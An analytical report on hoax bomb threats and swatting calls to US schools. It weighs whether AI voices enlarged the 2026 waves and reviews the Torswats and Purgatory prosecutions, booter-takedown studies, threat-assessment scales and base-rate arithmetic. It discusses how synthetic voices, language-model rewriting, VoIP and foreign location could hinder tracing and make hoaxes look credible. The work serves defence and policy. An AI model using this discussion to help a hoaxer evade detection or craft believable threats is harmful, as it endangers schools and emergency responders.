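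Some of the waves may share a sender. The Alamosa caller claimed to have planted explosives and to be planning to "shoot it up", and the message at one Wyoming school claimed there were bombs and threatened a shooting if anyone moved them. Particle.news reported that the caller in Anderson County, Kentucky, said the bombs were in trash cans. A man who phoned an Idaho elementary school a week earlier said the same, according to the Public Safety Threat Alliance. These are obvious things for a hoaxer to say, so the resemblance is weak evidence. However, the FBI said in its August 2026 announcement that recent incidents were part of "a larger coordinated effort" against many places at once. The announcement gave no counts, and its list of the signs of a hoax call did not include AI.

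When these reports appeared, nobody had publicly identified a sender in any of the waves with a suspected synthetic voice. In a wave that people made themselves, the U.S. Department of Justice charged Nathan Hayes, an 18-year-old from Oregon, over bomb threats to at least 17 Ohio high schools, and alleged that he also offered swatting for sale. MCAC's *Oregon teen charged for making threatening phone calls* adds that, by Hayes's account, he and several others called 35 schools, which led to a wave of lockdowns on 4 March 2026. He allegedly considered calling one school again to explain that he had done it out of boredom. Neither the Department of Justice's account nor MCAC's mentions AI.

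### Were the synthetic-voice waves larger?

The table compares the waves of hoax calls to schools. The counts are rough because some are of schools and others of districts, and most are minimums.

| Date and place | Voice, as described | Targets | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September–October 2022, 28 states | Man with a heavy accent, in many of the calls | 182 schools | Kuykendall |
| February 2023, Colorado | Man, with gunfire in at least one call | 14 schools and districts | Denver7, The Denver Gazette |
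| 2023, Vermont | Not described | 20 districts | VTDigger |
| January 2026, Colorado | AI, according to sheriffs | At least 14 schools | Ground News |
| January 2026, Wyoming | Computer-generated or disguised | More than 7 schools | Johnson |
| March 2026, Ohio | Several people | 17 to 35 schools | US Department of Justice, MCAC |
| May 2026, Kentucky | Suspected robocalls | No total | Compton |
| June 2026, Vermont | AI | 7 schools | VTDigger |
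| August 2026, Georgia | AI, according to a superintendent | 7 schools | WSB-TV |

Colorado and Vermont come closest to a before-and-after comparison, because both had a wave in 2023 and another in 2026. Denver7 listed 14 Colorado schools and districts that received calls in February 2023, and at least 14 schools received them in January 2026. In Vermont, the 2023 wave sent 20 districts into lockdown, and the 2026 wave reached seven schools. Automation did not produce a larger wave in either state, but two states are a small sample, and one busy caller could change the result.

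Colorado had another wave in between, in January 2024. The Gazette (2024) reported a mass threat against the state's schools that month and an emailed threat to synagogues across the Denver and Boulder areas.

The four synthetic-voice waves with a count reached at least 35 schools in total. Hayes said he and a few others had called the same number in Ohio, and it is about a fifth of the total for autumn 2022. If the effort of making calls had been the main limit, a sender with an automated system and a list of phone numbers could have reached hundreds of schools. Either the senders did not want to, or something other than effort stopped them. Phone companies may have blocked some of the calls, and schools may have deleted messages without reporting them, in which case the waves were larger than the counts.

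Automation may instead bring in new senders, because they can send automated messages overnight instead of spending a morning on live calls. There would then be more waves, each about the same size.

The number of waves is harder to judge. News reports describe at least seven multi-target waves of calls in the United States between January and November 2026, but nobody has compiled a comparable list for earlier years, and editors may be quicker to report a hoax when AI is part of the story. Impressions can also differ from counts. The Wyoming officer told Johnson that such threats were becoming more frequent, but also that his office dealt with them three or four times a year and was on track for the same number again.

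Threats that coincide by chance can also make a wave look bigger. Z93 Country's *School threats reported across Kentucky* (2026) lists that week's incidents by county, including a lockdown that began with a pupil's text message and turned out to be a misunderstanding. Georgia had another school bomb threat a week after the automated calls, but the Georgia Bureau of Investigation (GBI, 2026) attributed it to a man serving a life sentence in a state prison.

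Even a small wave can be very disruptive. The six Jackson County messages closed a whole school district because deputies could not search every building in time for the school day. In Wyoming, officers doubted the threat almost at once but still searched the schools with dogs. KBSI's *Kentucky State Police investigate wave of school threats across state* reports that many of the Kentucky calls came through the 911 system. Owensboro High School evacuated and then resumed lessons, while Anderson County's high school sent its students home.

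### What emergency call centres reported

APCO and the Public Safety Threat Alliance ran the only broad survey with questions about AI voices. Between 4 December 2025 and 30 January 2026, they collected 766 responses about swatting in the previous year.

| Swatting incidents in the past year | Responses |
| --- | --- |
| None | 65 |
| 1 to 5 | 473 |
| 6 to 10 | 100 |
| More than 10 | 68 |
| Could not say | 60 |

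Of the respondents, 641 (84%) had dealt with at least one incident. Counting each answer as the lowest number in its band gives a minimum of 1,821 incidents if every answer came from a different call centre. The alliance writes as if this were the case, but APCO International's *Understanding the Growing Threat of Swatting* describes the respondents as 766 professionals, so two colleagues at one centre could have reported the same calls.

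The respondents were also self-selected. Motorola Solutions' *The Evolution of Swatting* invited every agency to take part and introduced the subject as a weapon for profit, intimidation and geopolitical disruption. A centre that had just handled a bad case was probably more likely to answer than one that had never had a case, so 84% is probably too high for call centres in general.

The survey also ran only once, so it cannot show a trend. The alliance acknowledges this when describing its method, but goes on to write of a "statistical surge in swatting".

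The alliance counted 262 reports of AI-generated voices, which is 34% of its 766 respondents, or 41% of those who had an incident. Coverage of NPR's November 2026 story on AI voices gives 14% instead. The two figures probably have different denominators, with 34% being the share of respondents who reported an AI voice and 14% being AI's share of all the tactics they named. Respondents could evidently name several tactics, and 262 would be 14% of about 1,870 mentions. The alliance's counts for faked caller IDs (549), VoIP (466) and AI voices already add up to 1,277, so about 600 mentions of other tactics would produce the lower figure. Neither organization has confirmed this explanation.

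Neither figure measures the share of hoax calls that used AI. A centre with 12 hoaxes, one of them in a synthetic voice, would count once among the 262. The call takers also identified AI by a robotic tone, flat delivery or odd phrasing, which are typical of older speech software too. The true number could be higher or lower, because they may have mistaken older software for AI and would have missed any synthetic voice good enough to pass for a person.

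### Counts that cover several years

The steepest long-run rise on record happened mostly before AI calls became common. The Educator's School Safety Network, an American training organization, found that false reports of school shooters rose by 546% between 2018 and 2023. The city of Los Alamitos cites this figure in support of the California Legislature's *AB 1872*, according to an analysis of the bill. Synthetic voices had begun to appear by 2023, including in the Torswats recordings, so they may have contributed at the very end of this period, but they cannot explain the wave of autumn 2022.

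David Riedman of the K-12 School Shooting Database began tracking swatting calls after the wave of early 2023 and counted 728 incidents in the 2023–24 school year, or about 20 per week of term. In a 2025 blog post quoted by VTDigger, he wrote that the number had levelled off after the arrest of several serial swatters and that there were "still a few swatting calls per week". If "a few" means three to five, school swatting had fallen by three-quarters or more while synthetic voices were becoming better and cheaper.

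This is the best evidence against the simple claim that better voices lead to more hoaxes. But Riedman has since stopped counting, so his series ends before the calls of 2026. The number of hoaxes is also uncertain, because the alliance reports more than 850 verified calls for the same school year, at least 17% above his figure. One of them may have counted calls and the other incidents, but comparing an early figure from one source with a later figure from the other could easily show a trend that never happened.

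Cost estimates can't replace a count of hoaxes. TDR put the cost of the 2022 school hoaxes at more than $31 million and the cost of the 2025 wave at $62 million. The estimated cost about doubled, but the number of affected students barely changed, from over a million in 2022 to 1.1 million in 2025. Most of the increase therefore came from a higher cost per student.

The national database that the FBI started in 2023 should settle the question, but the FBI has said publicly only that the database has logged thousands of incidents, with no breakdown by year. Even yearly counts could mislead, because police report voluntarily and an increase might partly reflect more agencies joining. In the APCO survey, 598 respondents said they reported swatting to local investigators, but only 152 said they notified the FBI, and 277 said no outside body tracked their cases.

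Even a complete yearly count would not isolate AI's effect unless it recorded how each threat arrived and what kind of voice delivered it. Other influences were changing at the same time. Riedman attributes the fall in school swatting to arrests. If he is right, the loss of a few prolific callers could have hidden an increase in the number of people using synthetic voices.

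## Do arrests reduce hoaxes, and does AI make senders harder to trace?

An arrest can reduce hoaxes by stopping the person in custody (incapacitation), and it may frighten other people out of sending threats (deterrence). The sceptics' argument depends on deterrence, because they hold that the expected penalty, pF, keeps most potential senders from starting. If arrests work mainly by removing prolific callers, a tool that makes senders harder to trace would still do harm, but mostly by leaving those callers free for longer.

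### Certainty and severity

Research on ordinary crime supports the sceptics' emphasis on p. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarizes a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, lists as its first point that the certainty of being caught deters far more than the punishment does. Nagin's *Deterrence* states the finding more narrowly. Punishment is certain only if police catch the offender, prosecutors charge him and a court convicts him. Nagin concludes that the chance of apprehension deters more effectively than the severity of whatever follows.

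This agrees with the judicial opinion that Becker reported. It also means the formula, which weights p and F equally, understates the effect of a tool that makes senders harder to trace.

How well this carries over to hoaxes is uncertain. A burglar can see a patrol car, but a hoaxer at home has to guess p from news of arrests and what people tell him online. Many senders are also under 18. They can usually expect lighter punishment than adults, and confidentiality rules limit what other teenagers learn about the ones police catch.

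Even when American investigators trace a hoax to a sender abroad, they depend on another country to arrest him. Israel arrested Michael Kadar quickly, but other cases take years. SC Media's *Man sentenced for role in swatting attacks* (2026) reports on Callum Dare, a Welshman who helped run Doxbin, a site for publishing other people's personal details. Dare made no swatting calls himself, but he encouraged them and edited footage of the police responses to inspire more. The FBI alerted South Wales Police to him in 2019, and a court sentenced him to prison in July 2026.

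### Torswats

Alan Filion, the teenager behind Torswats, kept calling despite events that should have raised his estimate of p. FBI agents interviewed his father at the family's home in Lancaster, California, on 21 April 2022, according to WIRED's *YouTube, Discord, and Lord of the Rings Led Police to a Teen*. The same day, the owner of a Telegram channel linked to swatting joked about having been reported to the FBI. Prosecutors later charged Filion over calls that began about four months after the visit.

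He also started selling hoaxes around this time. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Teenager Sentenced To 48 Months For Nationwide Swatting Spree* quotes a January 2023 post in which he said he had started the business six to nine months earlier, which would be between April and July 2022. He therefore probably began charging for hoaxes after the FBI had been to his house.

Identifying him took a long time and did not involve his voice. In October 2022, investigators looking into threats to a school in Anacortes, Washington, found a Telegram user who had claimed responsibility, and the FBI spent months watching that user's channels. A private investigator, Brad Dennis, was pursuing the same person for livestreamers who had been swatted. In December, Dennis posed as a customer and used their chat to get a network address and a username that police did not have. He traced the username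 to a YouTube account and gave the FBI everything he had found.

The FBI then demanded records from Google and Discord, which showed that someone had logged into the YouTube account and a related Discord account from the same home internet connection in Lancaster. Several of the accounts had names from the invented languages of *The Lord of the Rings*, which also helped to connect them. Google's records led to five more accounts, whose search history, WIRED reports, included a query about text-to-speech for phone calls. On 15 July 2023 agents searched the home and seized Filion's phones and computers.

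The calls continued for almost six months after agents took Filion's devices in the search. *United States of America v. Alan W. Filion*, the U.S. Department of Justice's charging document, dates them from about August 2022 to early January 2024. Publicity had not stopped them for long either. When VICE exposed the service in April 2023, Torswats deleted the recordings and announced a break of at least a month, but by 12 May Filion was threatening a mosque in Florida. The calls stopped when police arrested him on 18 January 2024, 21 months after the FBI's first visit.

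Filion's calls therefore stopped because he was in custody, not because he was deterred. But national cases leave out any teenager who gives up hoaxes after the FBI speaks to his father.

Filion's arrest can explain only part of the fall in school swatting that David Riedman attributed to the arrest of serial callers. Filion averaged about five calls a week, and Riedman's figures imply a fall of at least 15 incidents a week. Even if Filion had called only schools, his arrest would account for at most a third of the fall, and many of his targets were homes, mosques and officials. Other arrests or deterrence may explain the rest, or Riedman's rough estimate for 2025 may be too low.

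### Purgatory

The Purgatory cases are a better test of deterrence, because a new group formed under the same name while the founders' punishment was in the news. The original group appeared in 2023. Its members called police through VoIP services to hide their numbers and identities, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. In one hoax, Evan Strauss of Virginia told police in Newark, Delaware, that he had heard shots in a school hallway, and moments later a partner in Maryland called to threaten a teacher by name. Other targets included the airport in Albany, New York, and a casino in Ohio.

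Police identified them anyway. Strauss pleaded guilty to the swatting charges on 21 July 2025. Grace, a member from Ohio, and Jarboe, a Maryland man who had helped create the group, also pleaded guilty. A court also sentenced Strauss to 15 years in prison about three weeks before the August 2025 university hoaxes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Virginia Man to Serve 15 Years for Stalking, Possession of Child Pornography*.

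On 21 August somebody opened a new Purgatory channel on Telegram. GPAHE found a link to the press release about Strauss's guilty plea among the channel's first posts. The new members clearly knew that the old ones had been caught, though it is unclear whether they knew them personally. *Information Sharing Following College Active Shooter Reports*, from the Center for Internet Security, describes an analysts' report that linked the group, with high confidence, to false reports at 10 or more universities between 21 and 25 August. The man who phoned Bucknell University while others listened claimed to be under house arrest already.

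This is hard to reconcile with the idea that news of an arrest frightens the people most likely to send hoaxes. In "The Com", the online network to which Purgatory belonged, members gain standing by documenting their crimes and by becoming notorious. For some of them, a federal case may make the name more attractive. A weaker reading is that a swatter could reasonably have expected a much shorter sentence than Strauss's 15 years, which were for stalking and child pornography, but he could not have concluded that VoIP made him untraceable.

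It is also unclear whether the first group's arrests reduced the number of calls. The need to open a new channel suggests that the original group had become inactive, which would fit incapacitation, but there is no monthly count of Purgatory calls to show when or by how much they fell.

Prosecutors in Philadelphia announced charges over the August 2025 calls about eight months later. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Charges Announced Against Member of Online Cybercriminal Group “Purgatory”* describes the defendant as a juvenile who called himself a member of the group and chose his targets at random. It adds that people who make such calls often believe nobody will catch or punish them. But federal law forbids prosecutors from disclosing a juvenile defendant's identity or the records of the case. Other teenagers can learn that the FBI caught somebody, but perhaps not who he was or what happened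 to him, which are the details most likely to convince them that they could be caught and punished too.

The automated calls to schools in Vermont and Georgia came after this announcement, so it did not end hoax waves. But different people may have been responsible for those calls, and nobody knows how many calls there would have been without the announcement.

### The closest measured parallel

Researchers can measure the effect of police action much better for denial-of-service attacks than for hoax calls, because sensors record the attacks and provide weekly counts. These attacks flood a website or home internet connection with unwanted traffic to knock it offline. (An attack is "distributed", or DDoS, if the traffic comes from many machines.) Like hoaxes, they are cheap. Websites called booters sell them by subscription, typically for $10 to $20 a month, and the customer needs almost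 no technical skill. Many customers are young gamers who want to disconnect an opponent, and some are pupils disrupting an online exam.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues used two sets of attack counts in *Booting the Booters* (2019). One covered five years and came from decoy machines that attackers tried to use to amplify their traffic. The other was the running totals that booters display on their sites. The researchers modelled the growth and seasonal pattern of the first set from June 2016 to April 2019, looked for periods when attacks fell well below the level the model predicted, and compared those periods with known police actions and court cases.

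*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar model to a larger operation. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those then working, and police arrested or charged seven people. In May 2023 the FBI seized 13 more addresses. This time the researchers had four sources of attack counts and a log of everyone who visited the seized sites.

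| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Sentencing over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Police seize the Webstresser booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack software and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
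| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three people, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| First global wave of seizures, December 2022 | 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks | Vu and colleagues |
| Second global wave, May 2023 | No significant effect | None | Vu and colleagues |

Police action reduced attacks, but none of these reductions lasted longer than about three months. Closing many services at once, or closing the place where customers found them, generally reduced attacks for longer than closing a single service.

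The evidence linking each fall to an event is weaker than it appears in the table. Collier and colleagues located the falls first and then matched them to events, so some matches could be coincidences, and they acknowledge that factors they did not know about may have caused the falls. The largest fall in the table followed a court case, but they still conclude that court cases have no consistent effect, because that fall varied greatly between countries and other disruptive events happened around the same time.

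The 2022 figure has a similar problem. Attacks often fall around Christmas, so Vu and colleagues treat the measured effect as an upper bound. The size of the measured drop also depends on the data source. Weekly attacks fell 18% in the booters' own totals, from about 55 million to 45 million, but fell by half in the data from one set of decoy machines.

More than half of the booter sites seized in the first wave returned, typically within a day, and all of those seized in the second wave returned, typically within two. Traffic to the new addresses was 80–90% below the old level, but the total number of attacks rebounded. The two largest services, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, had survived both waves.

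The most encouraging result for deterrence came from an advertising campaign. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid Google to show people in Britain who searched for booters a warning that booter attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. Growth resumed after it ended.

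Collier and colleagues think the warnings worked by undermining a widespread belief that booting was harmless and practically legal, rather than through classical deterrence, in which an offender recalculates his risk. The two explanations are hard to separate, since somebody who learns that an act is a crime also learns that p is above zero. If they are right, the same warnings would do less against hoaxes, because few people who tell the police that they have planted a bomb can believe it is legal.

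By 2023, users of a hacking forum expressed more fear of arrest than researchers had found there five years earlier, though Vu and colleagues note that few posts did so. The number of attacks still returned to its previous level. This is some evidence against the view that perceived risk determines how often people commit a cheap offence, but the people who post on forums may not be the ones who buy most of the attacks.

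The results by country don't show clearly whether being able to reach senders abroad matters. After police seized Webstresser, attacks on Russia did not fall significantly, which Collier and colleagues link to Russia's approach to extradition. But attacks on Britain did not fall significantly either, even though police had arrested one of the site's alleged administrators there. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

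Arrests have one advantage against live swatting that they lack against booters. Swatting has depended on a few people who were unusually willing to make calls, and an arrest removes one of them. When police close a booter, its customers can switch to another within minutes because the attack is automated. If AI automates the calls, the hoax trade would become more like the booter trade, and arresting a seller would probably achieve less.

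### How US law punishes hoaxes

Federal prosecutors have mostly used general laws about threats, extortion, stalking and conspiracy. Filion pleaded guilty to four counts of making interstate threats. Each count carries up to five years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Teenager Pleads Guilty in Florida to Making Hundreds of ‘Swatting’ Calls*. He received four years, a fifth of the 20-year maximum. Grace, the Ohio member of Purgatory, faced a maximum of 10 years.

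Actual prison sentences vary with the harm done and the charges available to prosecutors. Ashton Garcia, who targeted victims in the United States and Canada, received three years for extortion and for threats and hoaxes about explosives, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bremerton Washington, man sentenced to 3 years in prison*. Shane Sonderman received five years, according to the department's *Serial Swatter Sentenced to Sixty Months in Federal Custody*. His group swatted people to make them give up desirable social media usernames, and one of its calls led to the death of a grandfather in Tennessee. Tyler Barriss received 20 years after the Wichita shooting.

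A separate federal law on hoaxes, section 1038 of the criminal code, covers false information about a list of crimes that includes bombings and terrorism. It allows up to five years in prison, up to 20 if someone is seriously injured, and up to life if someone dies. A false report of a murder in a private house does not obviously fit that list. If the caller poses as a witness, as the Bucknell caller did, and threatens nobody, the report does not fit easily under the law on threats either. Filion was easier to charge because he usually claimed to be the attacker.

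Closing that gap would make some hoaxes easier to prosecute. If Nagin is right, raising the maximum sentences would probably do less, because they are already long compared with what a buyer pays or a prankster gains. A sender has more reason to doubt that anyone will find him than to doubt that the punishment would be severe.

### What AI hides and what it leaves behind

AI could lower p by concealing a sender's voice or writing style. How much this matters depends on how often voice or style is what gives a sender away. Suppose that police have an independent chance a of finding a sender through accounts and network records, and a chance v of finding him through his voice. Then

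p = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − v)

If a is 0.8% and v is 0.2%, p is almost exactly 1%, as in the earlier example. A perfect synthetic voice reduces v to zero and p to 0.8%, which lowers the sender's expected penalty by about $100, from $500 to $400. That reduction is a thousand times the 10 cents he could save on production. But if v is only 0.01%, the synthetic voice lowers his expected penalty by only $5.

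The known cases suggest that v is small for prolific callers. VICE noted that a synthetic voice hid what Torswats really sounded like, but investigators still found Filion through his accounts, his internet connection and a conversation with someone posing as a customer. His real voice would have helped them only once they had a suspect to compare it with. A synthetic voice can even help link calls. The one Torswats used sounded very consistent, and reporters matched his posted recordings to incidents in local news. More varied voices would make calls harder to link.

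Authorship attribution, which compares the style of an anonymous text with samples from known writers, also needs a suspect, or at least a list of possible authors. A bomb threat may be only a few sentences long, which leaves little text to compare. Rewriting it with a language model can remove habits such as misspellings and favourite phrases. This would matter most when a school suspects one of its own pupils and has their essays to compare, or when police want to show that one person wrote many threats. It matters much less when the sender could be anyone on the internet. Rewriting also doesn't hide traits that people show elsewhere, such as Filion's taste in usernames.

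The older obstacles have probably lowered p much more than AI has. VoIP accounts and false numbers hide where a call comes from, and being in another country can protect a caller from arrest even after police trace the call. A live caller in 2022 could have had all of these advantages without AI. But Strauss, Grace and Jarboe were caught even though they used VoIP, so these obstacles do not reduce p to zero.

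Using AI can also create evidence. A commercial voice or chat service may hold a customer's login details, payment records and the words he asked it to produce. The text-to-speech query in the Filion investigation was an early example of such evidence, although it came from a search engine and supported the case against him after other records had led to his home. An AI company's records could identify an unknown sender if police knew which service he had used. They would not help if he ran a model on his own computer, but the computer might hold evidence.

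AI may affect tracing more by changing who sends hoaxes. A seller has to advertise and deal with strangers, which is how Dennis reached Torswats. A pupil who makes his own hoax with a synthetic voice does neither and doesn't have to trust a seller, but he has an obvious connection to the target. Police in Iowa charged the local 16-year-old while the seller was still making calls. In August 2025, a bomb hoax emptied a college dormitory in New York State, and the FBI arrested a former student in Los Angeles over it less than four months later, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Student Arrested And Charged For Bomb Hoax On College Campus* (2025).

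People in other countries are the more worrying group. A synthetic voice could remove the foreign accent and mispronounced street names that give some callers away. The chance of punishing any one foreign sender would not change, but more of the people able to make a convincing call would be hard for American police to arrest. The caller with the heavy accent in 2022 disrupted schools across the country without such help, so the size of this effect depends on how much more often responders act when a caller sounds local.

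## When does a more believable threat change the response?

A more believable threat helps its sender only if officials respond more strongly to threats they find believable. Some officials respond to every threat with the same evacuation or the same armed officers, so a one-line email achieves as much as a polished one. Others practise triage, which means they assess each threat and match the response to it. A believable threat may then empty a school where a crude one would bring a single officer. The argument that fabricated evidence raises a hoax's chance of success therefore applies only where officials triage.

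### Full response and triage

The public schools of Broward County, Florida, switched from full response to triage in May 2024. Until then they had evacuated automatically after any bomb threat by phone, text or email. WPLG's *Under new policy, Broward schools won’t automatically evacuate after bomb threats* (2024) reports that threats had caused more than 175 disruptions since late April. On 10 May the district's head of safety told principals to assess with police how credible a threat was before evacuating anyone. Crude hoaxes had made full response too disruptive to keep. But the new rule also made believable evidence useful to hoaxers, because a bare email might no longer be enough to cause an evacuation.

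Principals may not follow the written rule. Travis (2024), in *Bomb threats in Broward schools won’t trigger automatic evacuations, new directive says*, reports that a principals' group criticized the change and said its members might keep evacuating because they had no training in judging credibility. A principal who is afraid of being wrong will still order a full response, much as officials in Hays evacuated the library despite their doubts.

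English police were already triaging emailed threats in March 2018. Humberside police, whose area had 19 affected schools, told schools that contacted them that they did not need to evacuate, according to Schools Week. Northumbria police also treated the emails as a hoax, but visited schools to reassure them. The emails took up some police time but did not empty the buildings.

Officials can reach opposite decisions about the same message, as Los Angeles and New York did in 2015. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2015) describes the email as "generic" and notes that it reached Los Angeles two weeks after a terrorist attack killed 14 people in nearby San Bernardino. KQED reported that New York's police commissioner, William Bratton, said the writer claimed to be a jihadist but made errors that showed he was a prankster. AI might have removed those errors. That could have mattered in New York, but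 would have made no difference in Los Angeles, where the crude version had already succeeded. New York's mayor also found the threat "outlandish", which is a problem with the story, not the writing.

In March 2025, one email reached nine schools in Northern Ireland. The Police Service of Northern Ireland sent officers to all nine and treated the message as a hoax. The three schools in Enniskillen stayed open, but a plain email was enough to close the six in Strabane and Ballycastle.

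Emergency call centres come close to responding fully to every threat. The Public Safety Threat Alliance describes a "no-fail" mandate, under which call takers must treat every report as valid until they have definite proof of a hoax. A caller therefore only has to avoid giving himself away, and realistic gunfire in the background adds little if officers are already on their way. In practice call takers use some judgment, as the Michigan police did when they recognized the man who had earlier called Bucknell University. The alliance wants them to use more, by asking for precise physical details and checking with a known contact at the site. That would move call centres towards triage, where a convincing performance helps the caller more, but it would also give them information that the caller doesn't control.

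### Making a threat and posing one

Threat assessors judge whether someone is likely to carry out a threat and what response it needs. They distinguish between making a threat and posing one. Someone makes a threat by saying he will do harm, and poses one if he intends to do it and has the means. A pupil who threatens his school only to get a day off, for example, makes a threat without posing one.

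Most people who bomb schools don't warn the school or other authorities first. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Problem of Bomb Threats in Schools* cites federal records of 1,055 incidents of bombs at American schools between January 1990 and February 2002, and only 14 came with such a warning. Attackers more often tell their peers. In nearly all of the 37 school attacks that the US Secret Service studied, the attacker had told a peer beforehand, but the peer alerted an adult in only two cases.

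The FBI published its scale for rating threats in 2000. O'Toole, in *The School Shooter*, defines three levels:

| Level | Typical features |
| --- | --- |
| Low | Vague or indirect, with details that are missing, inconsistent or implausible |
| Medium | More concrete, with some thought about method and perhaps a general time and place, but no strong sign of preparation |
| High | Direct, specific and plausible, with signs that the sender has already taken steps |

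A high-level threat almost always calls for immediate police action. Specific, plausible detail raises the level because it suggests that the sender has thought and prepared. O'Toole's counterexample is a pupil who writes that he will detonate hundreds of pounds of plutonium in the school auditorium at lunchtime the next day. His threat includes a time, a place and a weapon, but it is not plausible. Strong emotion does not raise the level, since no one has shown that angrier threats are more dangerous.

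This reasoning assumes that plausible detail takes thought, which is less true when a language model can supply the detail for someone who has planned nothing. O'Toole wrote that a threat alone cannot establish whether its author has the intention, ability or means to act, so her full method also examines the author's personality, family, school and social life. With an anonymous threat, assessors have only the message until police identify the sender. In the FBI unit's experience, most threats were anonymous or made under a false name, so the method is weakest in the cases where AI would help a hoaxer most.

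The scale also has little research behind it. O'Toole drew on nearly 25 years of casework, a review of 18 school shooting cases, and a 1999 symposium with 160 participants. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calls specificity the best guide to how serious a bomb threat is, but adds that no formal study confirms or refutes this widely held view. It was therefore unclear how much a detailed threat should worry a school even before AI made detail easy to add.

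Official guidance still uses the same three levels. The *Bomb Threat Management Annex Template* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), labels them "Lacks Realism", "Increased Level of Realism" and "Specific and Realistic". CISA's *Mass Bomb Threats* (2025) offers responses from continued monitoring to full evacuation. It also lists automated voices among the signs of a mass hoax campaign, so for now a synthetic-sounding voice should make a threat less credible.

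For anonymous threats to schools, CISA's *Anonymized Threat Response Guidance* (2024) combines the two rules. Schools must treat every threat as credible at first, but should begin with measures that barely disturb lessons, such as a few plain-clothes officers, and escalate only if they learn something worrying. Signs that the sender is nearby, references to particular pupils and original wording raise concern, while recycled photos, copied text and identical threats to many schools lower it. Don Hough, a school safety official at the agency, similarly told Stephens (2024) that such threats are nearly always hoaxes but that schools must take all of them seriously.

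The agency acknowledges that its advice has a weakness, because facts about a school and its pupils are often public and a hoaxer can make a threat look "eerily specific" after a simple search. It also warns that a visible, disruptive response rewards people who wanted disruption, and that repeated lockdowns can make staff complacent, but that a quieter response could delay help in a real attack.

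Britain takes some of this judgment away from head teachers. Norfolk County Council's *Evacuations and lock downs* tells schools to report every bomb hoax, however unconvincing. A Bomb Threat Analysis Centre then grades the threat, and police search advisers base their advice to the school on the grade. This would answer the Broward principals' objection, because specialists who see many threats make the assessment.

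### How many threats are real?

The base rate is the share of threats of a given kind that turn out to be real. There is no reliable figure for American schools. The *2025 Explosives Incident Report* from ATF, the federal agency that investigates bombings, counts 2,103 bomb threats in 2025, 555 of them against places of education. It also counts 254 bombings, but it does not show how many of the threats involved a bomb. Local police report voluntarily, and ATF says changes in reporting may partly explain why threats fell 33% from 2024.

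The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing could find no study behind the common claim that 90% of school bomb threats are hoaxes. It also cites an estimate from the insurer Hartford that 5 to 10% of threats involve real bombs, which is almost certainly much too high for schools. Even 5% of 555 threats would mean about 28 real bombs with warnings in a year, twice as many as the older federal records show in 12 years.

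Those records show 14 warnings in about 12 years, or slightly more than one a year. If American schools received about 11,500 bomb threats a year in that period, the base rate of such warnings was roughly 1 in 10,000. Nobody counted the national total, but 11,500 is plausible because a single Maryland school district reported 150 threats in one school year.

Records from the Irish Republican Army's bombing campaign give much higher rates. Mineta Transportation Institute's *The United Kingdom’s Response to the IRA's Terrorism Campaign* covers attacks on English transport. RUSI's *Inherent vulnerability*, by an adviser to the British Transport Police, describes a database that the force built after a 1991 explosion at London's Victoria station to sort threats. *Railway Disruption Due to Terrorism* (1992), from the Public Record Office of Northern Ireland, gives monthly figures for the railway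 there.

| Place and period | Threats | Real | Approximate base rate | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English transport, 1991–97 | 6,569 by telephone | 81 devices in 41 attacks | 1 in 80, if each device came with one warning | Mineta Transportation Institute |
| British railways, early 1990s to about 2004 | About 8,000 | Fewer than 40 | Below 1 in 200 | RUSI |
| Northern Ireland railway, November 1991 to October 1992 | 98 hoaxes and scares | 33 incidents | 1 in 4 | PRONI |

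The Northern Irish figure is the least comparable because "scares" may include suspicious objects and some of the real attacks may have come without a warning. Even so, a railway manager in Belfast in 1992 had much more reason to stop the trains after every call than an American principal has to evacuate a school.

The difference arose because the IRA, which was sending the real threats, wanted officials to believe its warnings. If they did, it could disrupt the railways with a phone call. The Mineta Transportation Institute argues that this credibility depended on real casualties. According to the Los Angeles Times article *IRA Code Words Spell Real Threat*, the group began using code words in the early 1970s, when police could not tell serious threats from pranks. A prankster who did not know the current code word could not imitate a genuine warning.

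During the 1997 British election campaign, the IRA also used its code words for bombs that did not exist. The Independent's *Nation defenceless against terrorist disruption tactics* reported that a call with a known code word was still certain to get a response. This was reasonable, because even a one-in-ten chance that a coded call was real would have been too high to ignore.

### What evidence is worth to a responder

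An illustrative example shows how fabricated evidence could change a decision. Suppose that a full response to a threat costs $30,000, within the range of the American estimates for one school, and that a real attack does $100 million of harm if nobody responds. Suppose also that responding prevents all of that harm. Responding is then worthwhile if the probability that the threat is real is above

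30,000 / 100,000,000 = 0.0003

or 3 in 10,000. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a bare threat falls below this threshold. Ignoring it has an expected cost of $10,000, a third of the cost of responding.

Now suppose that 20% of real threats come with evidence, such as a recording or a photograph, but only 1% of hoaxes do. A real threat is then 20 times as likely as a hoax to have such evidence, which is a likelihood ratio of 20. Out of 100,000 threats, 10 are real. Two of those and about 1,000 of the 99,990 hoaxes have the evidence, so the probability that a threat with evidence is real is 2 in 1,002, or about 0.002. That is well above the threshold, so responders should act on such a threat.

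If AI makes such evidence easy to fabricate, more hoaxes will include it. The table shows what happens if responders keep acting on every threat that has evidence.

| Hoaxes with evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a threat with evidence is real | Responses per 100,000 threats | Cost of responding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 20 | 0.002 | About 1,000 | $30 million |
| 5% | 4 | 0.0004 | About 5,000 | $150 million |
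| 10% | 2 | 0.0002 | About 10,000 | $300 million |
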